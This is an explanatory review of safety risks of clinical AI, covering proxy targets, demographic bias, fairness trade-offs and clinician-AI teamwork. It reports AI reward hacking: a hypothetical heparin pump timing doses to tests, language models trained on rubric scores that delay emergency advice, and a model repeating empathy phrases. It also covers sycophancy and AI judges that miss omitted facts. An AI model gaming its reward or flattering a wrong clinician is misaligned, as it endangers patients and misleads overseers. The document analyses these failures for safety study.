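# Misaligned objectives, demographic bias and clinician-AI teamwork as safety risks in clinical medicine

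## Clinical AI and the three ways it can fail patients

Clinical AI is software that uses patterns from past patients' data, or from very large bodies of text, to give clinicians predictions, image readings, draft documents or advice. For decades, hospitals have used simpler software that follows rules written by experts, such as one that warns a doctor who prescribes two drugs that clash. These rules work the same way every time, and anyone can read them. Developers build a learned model without such rules, by running it on many past cases with a recorded outcome and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. How it performs on the next patient depends on which cases they chose and which outcome they recorded.

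AI is now common in US hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used AI and 77% used generative AI, the kind that writes text. Generative AI use was up from 32% a year earlier. Among physicians, 81% use AI at work, up from 38% in 2023, according to *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the American Medical Association's summary of its 2026 survey.

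Clinical AI tools can harm patients in three broad ways. They can optimize for the wrong target, perform worse for some groups of patients than for others, and work poorly with the clinicians who use them.

### The tools, along one hospital stay

Mrs. Dunne, an invented patient, is 70 and comes to the emergency department short of breath. A doctor suspects a clot in her lungs and orders a CT scan. Before a radiologist opens the scan, an image reader (a program trained to recognize findings in medical images) marks a possible clot and moves her up the queue. In the 2025 survey, 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images. This is also the kind of clinical AI that regulators know best. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology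 and neurology.

An app records the conversation while the doctor takes a patient's history. A large language model, an AI system trained on text, then turns the recording into a draft note for the doctor to correct and sign. This is called ambient documentation, and it was the most common use, at 73% of hospitals.

On the ward, a program inside the electronic record recalculates a patient's chance of deteriorating whenever new vital signs or blood results come in, and alerts a nurse if it crosses a set threshold. The sepsis model sold by the record vendor Epic is a well-known example. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) defines predictive AI as statistical analysis and machine learning that sort patients into classes or give each one a risk score. In 2025, 70% of hospitals used it to predict risks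 for inpatients.

Mrs. Dunne's kidneys work poorly, so a junior doctor asks a language model how to dose her blood thinner. Scores, alerts and advice about a particular patient count as clinical decision support. Doctors more often ask AI general questions. In the AMA survey, 39% used it for summaries of research and standards of care, and 17% for help with diagnosis. When Mrs. Dunne goes home, a language model may draft her discharge summary, as happens in 34% of hospitals, and another score may determine whether a nurse phones her the following week, as happens in 59%.

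A patient like her can easily encounter several of these tools in one stay, since hospitals with any AI reported using it for about nine of the sixteen purposes on the survey's list. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device, so the software that writes her notes came into use without the review that the software that reads her images went through.

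### Three risks

A misaligned objective is a target, set in training or by instruction, that differs from the patient's benefit. Suppose the developers of the follow-up score trained it on records of who came back to the same hospital within thirty days. Mrs. Dunne lives two counties away, and when she falls ill again the ambulance takes her to a different hospital. The training data counts patients like her as successes, so the score ranks her low and nobody calls her. The score is working as designed, and more data of the same kind would only make it better at predicting the wrong outcome. Coming back to the same hospital is a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, which here is getting ill again.

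Demographic bias means systematically worse errors or advice for patients of a given race, sex, age, income or other group. Suppose the ward also has a camera tool that spots early pressure sores. Experts examined every patient in its training photographs, so the labels are right, but nine in ten of the photographs show light skin. The tool misses twice as many sores on dark skin as on light skin. This is hard to see in its overall accuracy because most of the patients in the test set had light skin too.

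The third risk is poor teamwork between clinician and AI. Suppose the image reader, which is right on 97 scans in 100 in every demographic group, misses a small clot and marks Mrs. Dunne's scan as clear. The radiologist would have found the clot if she had read the scan alone. But she is at the end of a night shift and has seen the image reader be right all week, so she gives the scan a few seconds and misses the clot too. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. Teamwork can also fail in the opposite way, through alert fatigue, as when a nurse who has answered twenty false alarms ignores the twenty-first. Hospitals hope for complementarity, where clinician and AI together do better than either alone.

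Deskilling, in which clinicians lose abilities they no longer practice, is a slower version of the teamwork problem. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, found limited evidence of this in earlier reviews of decision support. He thought it more apparent that people who train with a tool never learn to work without it. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians were concerned about skill loss.

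Each risk needs a different repair, which is a practical way to tell them apart. More photographs of dark skin would help the pressure-sore tool, but the follow-up score needs a different label, and the radiologist might do better if she read the scan before seeing the machine's answer. The risks can also overlap, because a misaligned objective can produce a demographic bias. If poorer patients change hospitals more often, for example, the follow-up score's bad label will hurt them most.

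*Safety challenges of AI in medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the general hazards differently, into reliability, which includes bias and calibration, and alignment, which covers both badly specified objectives and the interaction between people and AI. This grouping makes sense because in both alignment cases the system works as built and the patient is still harmed. But it puts a developer's one-time choice of training label in the same category as the habits of a tired radiologist, which a hospital has to manage every night.

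### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" causes much confusion in this literature. In statistics, it means a systematic difference between an estimate and the true value, which can occur without prejudice, as *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* points out. A scale that reads two kilograms too high for everyone is biased in this sense. Demographic bias means that errors fall unevenly across groups of patients, and a model can have it even when its average prediction is exactly right. Automation bias is the tendency of the person using a system to rely too heavily on its output.

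NIST, the US standards agency, similarly divides bias into statistical, systemic and human bias. Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026), in *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, warn that such categories may interact but are not interchangeable. They also receive unequal attention in the literature. Of the 22 studies of medical AI in the scoping review *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity*, 21 raised social bias, 16 technical bias and only 6 psychological bias, which includes automation bias. A review about equity will naturally emphasize social bias, but a hospital that checks its tools "for bias" may still have checked for only one of the three kinds.

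### What an accuracy figure means

Suppose a deterioration score runs on 1,000 ward patients, of whom 50 go on to deteriorate. The numbers are invented.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients who triggered an alert (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of the other patients who did not trigger one (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were correct (40 of 135, or 30%). Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is 89.5%, but it is a poor guide because a program that never gave an alert would score 95%.

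Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain why sensitivity and positive predictive value are so easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, but nobody knows the outcome yet when the alert goes off. The nurse has only the alert, so the relevant measure for her is positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and seven in ten of hers are false.

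That share depends heavily on how common the condition is. Move the same score to a sicker unit, where 200 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, and it gives 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 67%. Sensitivity and specificity have not moved. As *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) sets out, sensitivity uses only the patients with the condition and specificity only those without it, so changing nothing except the ratio between them leaves both alone. (Real wards differ in more than the ratio, and then both can shift.)

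Real tools show the same effect. Van Calster and colleagues examined a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, tested on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At the usual cut-off, it flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer. Its specificity was only 64%, far below that of the invented ward score, yet 72% of its positive results were correct because nearly half the women had the disease. Many Apple Watch wearers, by contrast, are healthy, and Challen cites early results from a large study in which follow-up recordings confirmed only 34% of the watch's alerts for an irregular heartbeat.

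All of these figures require a cut-off, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ovarian model reached 0.91.

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, not whether the predicted risks are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every risk from the ovarian model by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extreme risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation. The AUROC does not measure calibration, which means that among patients given a 20% risk, for example, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. Despite its AUROC of 0.91, the ovarian model underestimated risk overall,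 with 23% more cancers than its predicted risks added up to.

There is also no AUROC above which a model becomes useful, because usefulness depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the table, 40 true alerts come with 95 false ones, so using the score is better than having no alerts only if a false alert does less than 40/95, or about two-fifths, as much harm as a true alert does good. This condition is easy to meet when an alert leads a nurse to check on the patient, but may not be when it leads to treatment with a risky drug. Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, a measure based on this reasoning, alongside the AUROC and a calibration plot.

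### From AI safety to patient safety

The list of AI hazards now used in medicine began outside the field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design, and sorted them by where the design went wrong. Its running example was an office cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot only for finishing quickly, it may knock over a vase (a negative side effect). If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may cover the mess up (reward hacking). Sometimes the designers know the right objective but can check it only rarely, because checking takes too much time or money (the problem of scalable oversight). In other cases the objective is right but the learning goes wrong, and the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration) or carries office habits onto a factory floor (distributional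 shift).

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) applied these five problems to medicine in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, added six more, and ordered all eleven by how soon they expected each to matter.

| Hazard | What goes wrong in medicine | Expected in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Patients or equipment differ from the training data | Short term |
| Insensitivity to impact | Training ignores that a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm | Short term |
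| Black box decision making | Nobody can inspect the grounds for an output | Short term |
| Unsafe failure mode | The system gives a prediction when data are missing or confidence is low | Short term |
| Automation complacency | Busy clinicians stop checking a usually reliable system | Medium term |
| Reinforcement of outmoded practice | A model trained on old records cannot adapt when, say, a drug is withdrawn | Medium term |
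| Self-fulfilling prediction | The prediction changes care in a way that makes it come true | Medium term |
| Negative side effects | A ventilator keeps oxygen levels up and damages the lungs | Long term |
| Reward hacking | A heparin pump gets the blood test right only at the moment of testing | Long term |
| Unsafe exploration | A system that learns on the job tries dangerous doses | Long term |
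| Unscalable oversight | Safe use needs more monitoring than anyone can supply | Long term |

There were already examples of the short-term hazards. One kidney-injury model gave more false positives as the injury became rarer, and a system for reading eye scans worked on one make of scanner but failed on another. The table has no separate row for demographic bias. Challen and colleagues noted that automated triage could perpetuate inequality, but said the question was beyond their article's scope.

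They called the four long-term hazards "merely theoretical in medicine" because they associated these hazards with autonomous machines that keep learning at the bedside. At least two of the four are now present in medicine, but they arrived with language models. The clearest example is unscalable oversight. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, cites evaluations in which ambient documentation tools introduced errors into 70% of notes, and in which 7.1% of AI-drafted replies to patients carried a risk of severe harm. Newer tools may well do better, but a doctor can confirm that a given note is accurate only by checking it against her memory of the conversation, which uses up the time the tool was meant to save. AHRQ also argues that keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough, since the machine's output shapes the judgment of the person checking it.

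Reward hacking already occurs in a less literal form. Developers tune language models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. These ratings are a proxy for correctness, and a model can get a high rating by agreeing with a doctor who is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Negative side effects vary in degree and can occur without a ventilator being involved. For example, an alert may catch more deteriorating patients while its false alarms pull nurses away from others. Unsafe exploration still looks mostly theoretical, at least for regulated devices in the United States, where the FDA reviews a device as it stands and expects manufacturers either to submit later changes or to set them out in advance.

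At least one of the hazards that Challen and colleagues call medium-term already existed when they wrote. They cite a 2003 study of electrocardiogram readings as an example of clinicians following a machine's advice.

### Which study answers which question

Challen repeats the principle, from guidelines for judging diagnostic tests, that there is no reason to use even an accurate test if it does not improve outcomes that matter to patients. He also wants studies to routinely compare clinicians using a tool with clinicians working without it. An AUROC measures neither patient outcomes nor the difference a tool makes to clinicians' performance, and other study designs measure only part of this.

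| Study design | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical argument | Can this failure happen, given the stated assumptions? | Whether the assumptions hold in a real hospital |
| Audit of an algorithm in use | How accurate is it on actual patients, and for which groups? | Whether its errors changed anyone's care |
| Test that changes only the patient's described group | Does the output depend on race, sex or income? | How often this matters with real records |
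| Test with harmful instructions or planted mistakes | Will a language model go along with them? | How often clinicians would cause or catch this |
| Experiment with clinicians on prepared cases | Does right or wrong advice change their decisions? | Whether they behave the same way at work |
| Randomized trial in live care | Does using the tool change what happens to patients? | Rare harms, and effects in other hospitals |
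| Observation of routine use | What changes after the tool arrives, and over the years? | Whether the tool caused the change |
| Incident reports | What kinds of harm have occurred? | How common they are |

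## What can be shown by mathematics alone

There is a mathematical argument for each of the three risks that requires no patient data and nothing harder than fractions. These arguments can show that a failure is possible, or that two goals conflict, before anyone builds a tool.

### Gaming a measured target

Heparin stops blood from clotting. Too little leaves a patient at risk of clots and too much causes bleeding, so nurses check its effect with a blood test and adjust the dose. Challen and colleagues imagined a pump that learns to set the dose and earns a reward when the test result falls in the safe range. The pump might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test. The results would look good, but the patient's clotting would be uncontrolled for the rest of the day.

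An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose nurses draw blood every six hours, and a steady infusion keeps the patient in the safe range 90% of the time. About 90% of tests then come back in range. If the pump instead gives a pulse before each test, the patient is in range for only one hour in six, or 17% of the day, but every test falls within that hour and comes back in range. Training keeps whatever earns the most reward, so a reward that counts in-range tests favors the pulses, even though the steady infusion keeps the patient in range more than five times as long.

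This can happen only if the reward depends solely on the tests, the pump can predict when the next test is coming, and the drug acts and wears off quickly enough for the patient to be in range at the tests but out of range for most of the time between them. If nurses drew blood at random times, the pump could no longer predict the tests. The expected share of tests in range would then equal the share of hours in range, so the pulses would earn 17%. Testing every hour would also work, but it would require 24 blood draws a day.

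Developers of medical language models now face a real version of this problem. Doctors cannot read every answer a model gives during training, so developers have a second language model, an AI judge, grade each answer against a written list of criteria (a rubric) and add up the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports what happened when models for clinical consultation were trained on such a total. Coverage scores rose by 5 points, but appropriateness scores fell by 28, to less than half the untrained model's score. In one answer, the advice to seek emergency care first appeared two thousand characters in. When judges from two model families compared pairs of answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

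*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a summed reward lets a model delay the decisive instruction and recover the lost points with extra advice. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for telling a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, deducts 2 if that instruction comes late, and gives 1 point for each of six lesser pieces of advice. A short answer that gives only the ambulance instruction earns 4 points, while a long answer that gives all the lesser advice first earns 8 (4 − 2 + 6).

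A team can cause the same drift without training anything, by trying many prompts and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs in which the judges detected added or altered facts in a clinical note well but detected a missing fact little better than chance. Selecting notes with such a judge does not discourage omissions and may make them more common. This evidence is about the quality of text, and the training studies did not measure harm to patients.

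One defense is a veto, a penalty too large for points elsewhere to offset. *Doctor-R1* (2025) reports that its model, trained to question patients, repeated empathetic phrases early in training to raise its empathy score while giving little information. Its reward includes a veto on false or unsafe advice. In the chest pain example, a veto on a late ambulance instruction would make the longer answer lose. But a veto only covers failures that somebody thought to list and that the judge can detect.

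### Forecasts that come true because staff act on them

The pump's problem was a poor measurement, but a forecast can do harm even when its outcome is measured perfectly, because staff act on it and their actions change the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they get worse forecasts and lose the treatment, even though their tumors respond better to radiation.

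Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. The figures are invented.

| | Fast-growing tumors: alive at six months | Slow-growing tumors: alive at six months | Total alive | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumors treated | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 90 | 0.75 |

After the change, thirty more patients die, yet the model appears to have improved. Because the model has only two possible forecasts, its AUROC (counting ties as half) is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumors and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with fast-growing tumors. These shares were 70/120 and 50/80 before the change, which average 0.60, and 70/90 and 80/110 afterward, which average 0.75. The AUROC rose because withholding treatment widened the difference in survival between the two groups.

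Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if, once staff treat patients according to its forecasts, some group does worse than under the old policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before. The tumor model meets both definitions. They prove that a model will always be self-fulfilling when the hospital reserves treatment for patients with good forecasts and the treatment never worsens the predicted outcome in either group. The proof does not depend on the model's original AUROC, so starting with a more accurate model does not prevent this.

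A model can also score worse because it helped patients. Suppose the hospital had instead responded to forecasts of poor survival by giving patients with fast-growing tumors an additional treatment, and their survival had risen from 50% to 70%, saving twenty more patients. Both groups would now survive at the same rate, so the AUROC would fall to 0.50, no better than guessing. If the hospital then withdrew the model for poor performance, it would give up that gain in survival. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If staff respond with fluids and steroids and the patient's blood pressure stays up, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

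So whether a change in AUROC is good news depends on what the hospital did before and what it does now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked through the combinations:

| Earlier policy | New policy | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients likely to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients likely to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
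| Treat no one | Treat only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In each row of the table, the new policy changes treatment for only one of the two groups. A rising AUROC means the gap between the groups has widened, so either the healthier group got better or the sicker group got worse, depending on the policies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend the table for judging a model that a hospital has already put into use without proper evaluation, and do not recommend it for testing new ones.

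A calibration check would have caught the problem with the tumor model at first, since the model forecast 120 survivors and only 90 lived. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain on recent data. The new model would give patients with fast-growing tumors a 20% chance of survival. That forecast is now correct, and it would seem to justify withholding their treatment even more strongly. Balcarcel and colleagues describe this feedback loop for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose forecast survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant gets a forecast of 9%, goes without the machine and dies. After several years of such refusals, the retrained model puts the chance at 0%, and no one would notice if better machines had meanwhile made these patients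 treatable.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcome it predicts. Good calibration on the old records means that the forecast for each group equals the group's old survival rate, and good calibration after deployment means that the same forecast equals the new rate, so the two rates are equal. The difference between them is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment. Since that product is zero, either staff treated the group as before or the treatment made no difference to its survival.

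They conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions, which goes a little too far. Their own example assumes that radiation does nothing for slow-growing tumors, so if the hospital stopped giving it to those patients, it would spare them the side effects without changing survival or calibration. The proof also requires each group to have its own score. When different kinds of patients share a score, gains for some can cancel out losses for others.

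The argument assumes a very simple setting, in which the model uses one feature with two values, the earlier policy treats either everyone or no one, staff follow a strict cut-off, and the mix of patients stays the same. In simulations of this setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and some of these models had AUROC gains of more than 0.1. The simulations make the failure plausible but do not show how many hospital models have it. The practical worry is that ordinary validation would not detect it. *From algorithms to action* objects that the checklist the American Joint Committee on Cancer uses to endorse risk models does not screen out models that are accurate in validation but harmful in use.

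Real doctors rarely treat everyone alike, which makes the records harder to interpret. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients admitted after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew life support or another crisis, such as organ failure, intervened. If developers label all these patients as failures to recover, the model largely learns when doctors tend to withdraw life support. If developers exclude these patients, they test the model only on those whose outcome was clearer. Shen and colleagues used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chances had treatment continued. Models with similar AUROCs on the known outcomes gave quite different forecasts for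 the unknown ones, and bringing the forecasts of the team's own model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. The experts' estimates may also be wrong, and no later event can show whether they are.

### Forecasting the effect of treatment

The usual response to these problems is prediction under intervention, which estimates how the same patient would do with and without a treatment. In the tumor example, patients with fast-growing tumors have a 50% chance of survival with radiation and 20% without, while those with slow-growing tumors have a 70% chance either way. Patients with slow-growing tumors therefore rank first by survival, but those with fast-growing tumors rank first by benefit. Treating only the patients with fast-growing tumors gives 120 survivors, as many as before, with half the radiotherapy.

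No statistical method can recover the 20% from this hospital's records, because the hospital treated everyone. The number would have to come from a randomized trial or from places where similar patients went untreated. In the second case, researchers must also assume that nothing missing from the records affected both who got treatment and who survived. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) point out in *Precision psychiatry* that this assumption can't be tested.

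Making repeated forecasts for the same patient creates another problem. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied several such models to the records of 4 million people in the UK to forecast heart disease and stroke. Suppose a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts taking tablets and returns with a pressure of 130. A model that lowers the predicted risk for both the tablets and the lower pressure counts the same benefit twice. The paper's first solution was to keep using the untreated pressure of 140 at later visits. To handle many treatments at once, it had to assume that the risk factors each treatment acts on are known, and that if two treatments change blood pressure equally, that change has the same effect on disease.

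Seyedsalehi and colleagues were responding to an article which held that prediction models without causal reasoning may be futile at best and harmful at worst, a claim they call overstated. Many tools identify people who are at high risk under current care, so that clinicians can offer them additional help that works on average. I think the disagreement is narrower than it looks, and depends on whether the people at highest risk also stand to benefit. They probably do with cholesterol-lowering drugs, but in the radiotherapy example the hospital was taking treatment away from the people who benefited most.

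A hospital can also check whether its forecasts affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes an algorithm that runs an intervention test on a set number of cases and returns a yes or no. A hospital could rerun it at intervals. To learn whether the effect is good or bad, van Amsterdam and colleagues favor trials that give the model to a random subset of caregivers.

### Why equal error rates and equal predictive values conflict

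The deterioration score had a higher positive predictive value on a unit with sicker patients, and the same arithmetic applies to two groups of patients in one hospital. Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 80 |
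| False alerts | 80 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

The test makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, so it is fair by one reasonable standard. But an alert is right two times in three in group A and less than half the time in group B, so the test is unfair by another.

No adjustment can satisfy both standards. The odds that an alert is correct equal the odds of having the disease multiplied by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), which for this test is 0.8/0.1, or 8. In group A the odds of disease are 1 to 4, so the odds that an alert is correct are 8 to 4, or two correct alerts for each false one. In group B the odds of disease are 1 to 9, so the odds that an alert is correct are 8 to 9. Equal error rates give both groups the same multiplier, and multiplying different starting odds by the same number gives different results. The only exception, for a test that detects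 any cases, is when it gives no false alerts.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equivalent equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica had found that the tool's error rates were worse for Black defendants than for white ones, and the company behind COMPAS replied that its predictive values were equal for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal predictive values made unequal error rates unavoidable.

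The hospital could equalize predictive values by raising the cut-off for group B. Suppose the test then gives 60 correct alerts and 30 false ones in that group, which brings its predictive value there up to 67%. It now misses 40 of every 100 sick patients in group B, compared with 20 of every 100 in group A.

Dropping the cut-off and giving staff the risk score itself does not help. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three requirements at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rate of disease. The requirements are that the score is calibrated within each group, that sick people have the same average score in both groups, and that healthy people do too.

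Let p be a group's disease rate, y the average score of its sick members, and x the average score of its healthy members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its disease rate, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The right-hand side is 1/4 for group A and 1/9 for group B, so x and y cannot both be the same in the two groups unless prediction is perfect, with x = 0 and y = 1. For example, if sick people average 60% in both groups, healthy people must average 10% in group A and about 4% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three demands (calibration, equal averages for sick people and equal averages for healthy people) only when prediction is nearly perfect or the disease rates are nearly equal.

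### Choosing a measure for screening and for rationing

Because a hospital cannot meet every goal at once, it has to decide which errors matter most for the task. In a courtroom, a high-risk label can bring a harsher penalty, so the person wrongly given the label suffers. In a clinic, the label usually brings more care, so the sick patients who don't receive the label suffer.

Equal sensitivity is a sensible priority for screening, where many people take a cheap test for hidden disease and those with an alert take a better one. Sick people should have the same chance of an alert whichever group they belong to. The drawback is more unnecessary follow-up in the group with less disease. In the example, group A has one false alert for every two cases found, while group B has slightly more than one for every case found. That may be acceptable if the follow-up is another blood test, but the predictive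 value deserves more weight if it is a biopsy.

Rationing is different because the number of places is fixed. If a hospital has twenty places in a nurse-visit program and wants to give them to the patients at highest risk, a score of 30% should mean a 30% risk in both groups. Otherwise a place may go to someone who needs it less. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if a score is not calibrated within groups, staff have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. When places are limited, requiring equal sensitivity in both groups can mean passing over patients at higher risk.

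However, calibration alone does not make rationing fair. A score can be perfectly calibrated to the wrong label, such as a patient's future costs instead of how ill the patient is. It can also contain less information about one group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, and so miss out when places go to those with the highest scores.

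Suppose two groups of 100 people each include 20 who will fall ill. The first group has good medical records, and the score puts 20 of its members at 60% risk and 80 at 10%. The second has patchy records, and the score puts 50 at 30% and 50 at 10%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, and each adds up to 20 expected illnesses. If a hospital has 20 places and gives them to the people with the highest scores, all 20 go to the first group. Given the information available, this is the best use of the places, because it reaches about 12 people who will fall ill, compared with about 6 if the places went to the second group's highest scorers. But the second group gets nothing despite having just as much illness. Changing the cut-off would only move places between the groups, whereas better records for the second group would let the hospital find the people in it who need help.

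The fairness conflict does not justify every gap between groups. For example, the mathematics does not force the pressure-sore tool to miss twice as many sores on dark skin. If more training photographs let it find more of those sores without extra false alerts, its sensitivity and predictive value for dark skin would both rise. The disease rates in the calculation also need checking. Doctors may have diagnosed only half the cases in group B, in which case its true rate is 20% and the apparent conflict comes from incomplete records.

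### When a clinician and a model beat the model alone

Suppose a clinician working alone is right on 75 of 100 cases and a model is right on 85. Together they will not necessarily be right on more than 85. The room for improvement depends on how often they are wrong about the same cases, and achieving any improvement also depends on how the clinician responds to the model's advice.

Suppose that out of 100 cases, the clinician is wrong on 25, the model is wrong on 15, and both are wrong on 8. Then only the model is right on 17 cases (25 − 8), only the clinician is right on 7 (15 − 8), and both are right on the remaining 68.

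Assume that the clinician forms an opinion, looks at the model's answer, and then either sticks with the opinion or switches. Agreement changes nothing, so the 68 stay right and the 8 stay wrong. Let *a* be the share of the 17 cases in which the clinician accepts the model's right advice, and *w* the share of the 7 in which the clinician yields to its wrong advice. The team then gets 68 + 17*a* + 7(1 − *w*) cases right, or more simply:

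team = 75 + 17*a* − 7*w*

| Accepts right advice (*a*) | Yields to wrong advice (*w*) | Team's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 74.2 | Worse than the clinician alone |
| 60% | 30% | 83.1 | Better than the clinician, worse than the model |
| 80% | 30% | 86.5 | Better than both |
| 100% | 100% | 85 | Same as the model |
| 100% | 0% | 92 | The best possible |

The team beats the clinician alone whenever 17*a* is greater than 7*w*, where *a* is the share of right advice the clinician accepts and *w* is the share of wrong advice the clinician accepts. Even a clinician who accepts all the wrong advice needs to accept only 42% of the right advice. Beating the model alone is much harder, because 17*a* − 7*w* has to be more than 10. A clinician who accepts no wrong advice must still accept at least 59% of the right advice, and one who accepts half the wrong advice must accept about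 80% of the right advice.

Each time the clinician overrules the model, the team gains a case over the model alone if the model was wrong and loses one if it was right. Complementarity therefore requires more good overrides than bad ones. There are 17 chances to make a bad override and only 7 to make a good one, so the clinician has to reject wrong advice at more than 2.4 times the rate of right advice. A clinician who cannot tell wrong advice from right will accept both at the same rate, *a*, and the team's score is then 75 + 10*a*, which is never above 85. Telling such a clinician to trust the model more or less only moves the score between 75 and 85.

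The team's best possible score depends on how many cases the clinician and the model both get wrong. If the clinician also got all 15 of the model's mistaken cases wrong, the team could not score above 85, however well the clinician used its advice. If they were both wrong on only 3 cases, the team could reach 97. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate models would therefore benefit from checking which model's mistakes overlap less with those of its staff, since accuracy figures do not show this.

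A better model can even make the team worse. Suppose a careful clinician accepts 90% of a model's correct advice and 10% of its wrong advice, for a team score of 89.6. An update then raises the model's own score from 85 to 88. Impressed by its record, the clinician starts to follow it every time, and the team's score falls to 88.

Hospitals cannot run a new trial for each model update. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) proposes using data from an earlier randomized trial to calculate the best and worst that could happen to patients under a new model. The method assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that people put more trust in a model that performs better on a given kind of patient. The two terms in the formula above represent the benefit of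 more trust when the model is right and the harm when it is wrong. Trial data can contradict these assumptions but cannot prove them, and so far Zhang and colleagues have demonstrated the method only in a simulation. They also assume that the prediction does not affect the true answer. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, since a prediction does not change whether a scan shows a clot, but it fails for forecasts like the one in the tumor example.

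The team arithmetic also has weak points. It counts every mistake equally, although missing a clot is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. It assumes that the final answer is always wrong when the clinician and the machine are both wrong, although a disagreement between them might make the clinician think again. Most importantly, it assumes that the clinician would still get 75 cases right before looking at the advice. A radiologist who sees the machine's mark first may never form an independent opinion, and one who has relied on the machine for years may no longer score 75. The values of *a* and *w* have to come from experiments with clinicians.

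## Audits of algorithms already in hospital use

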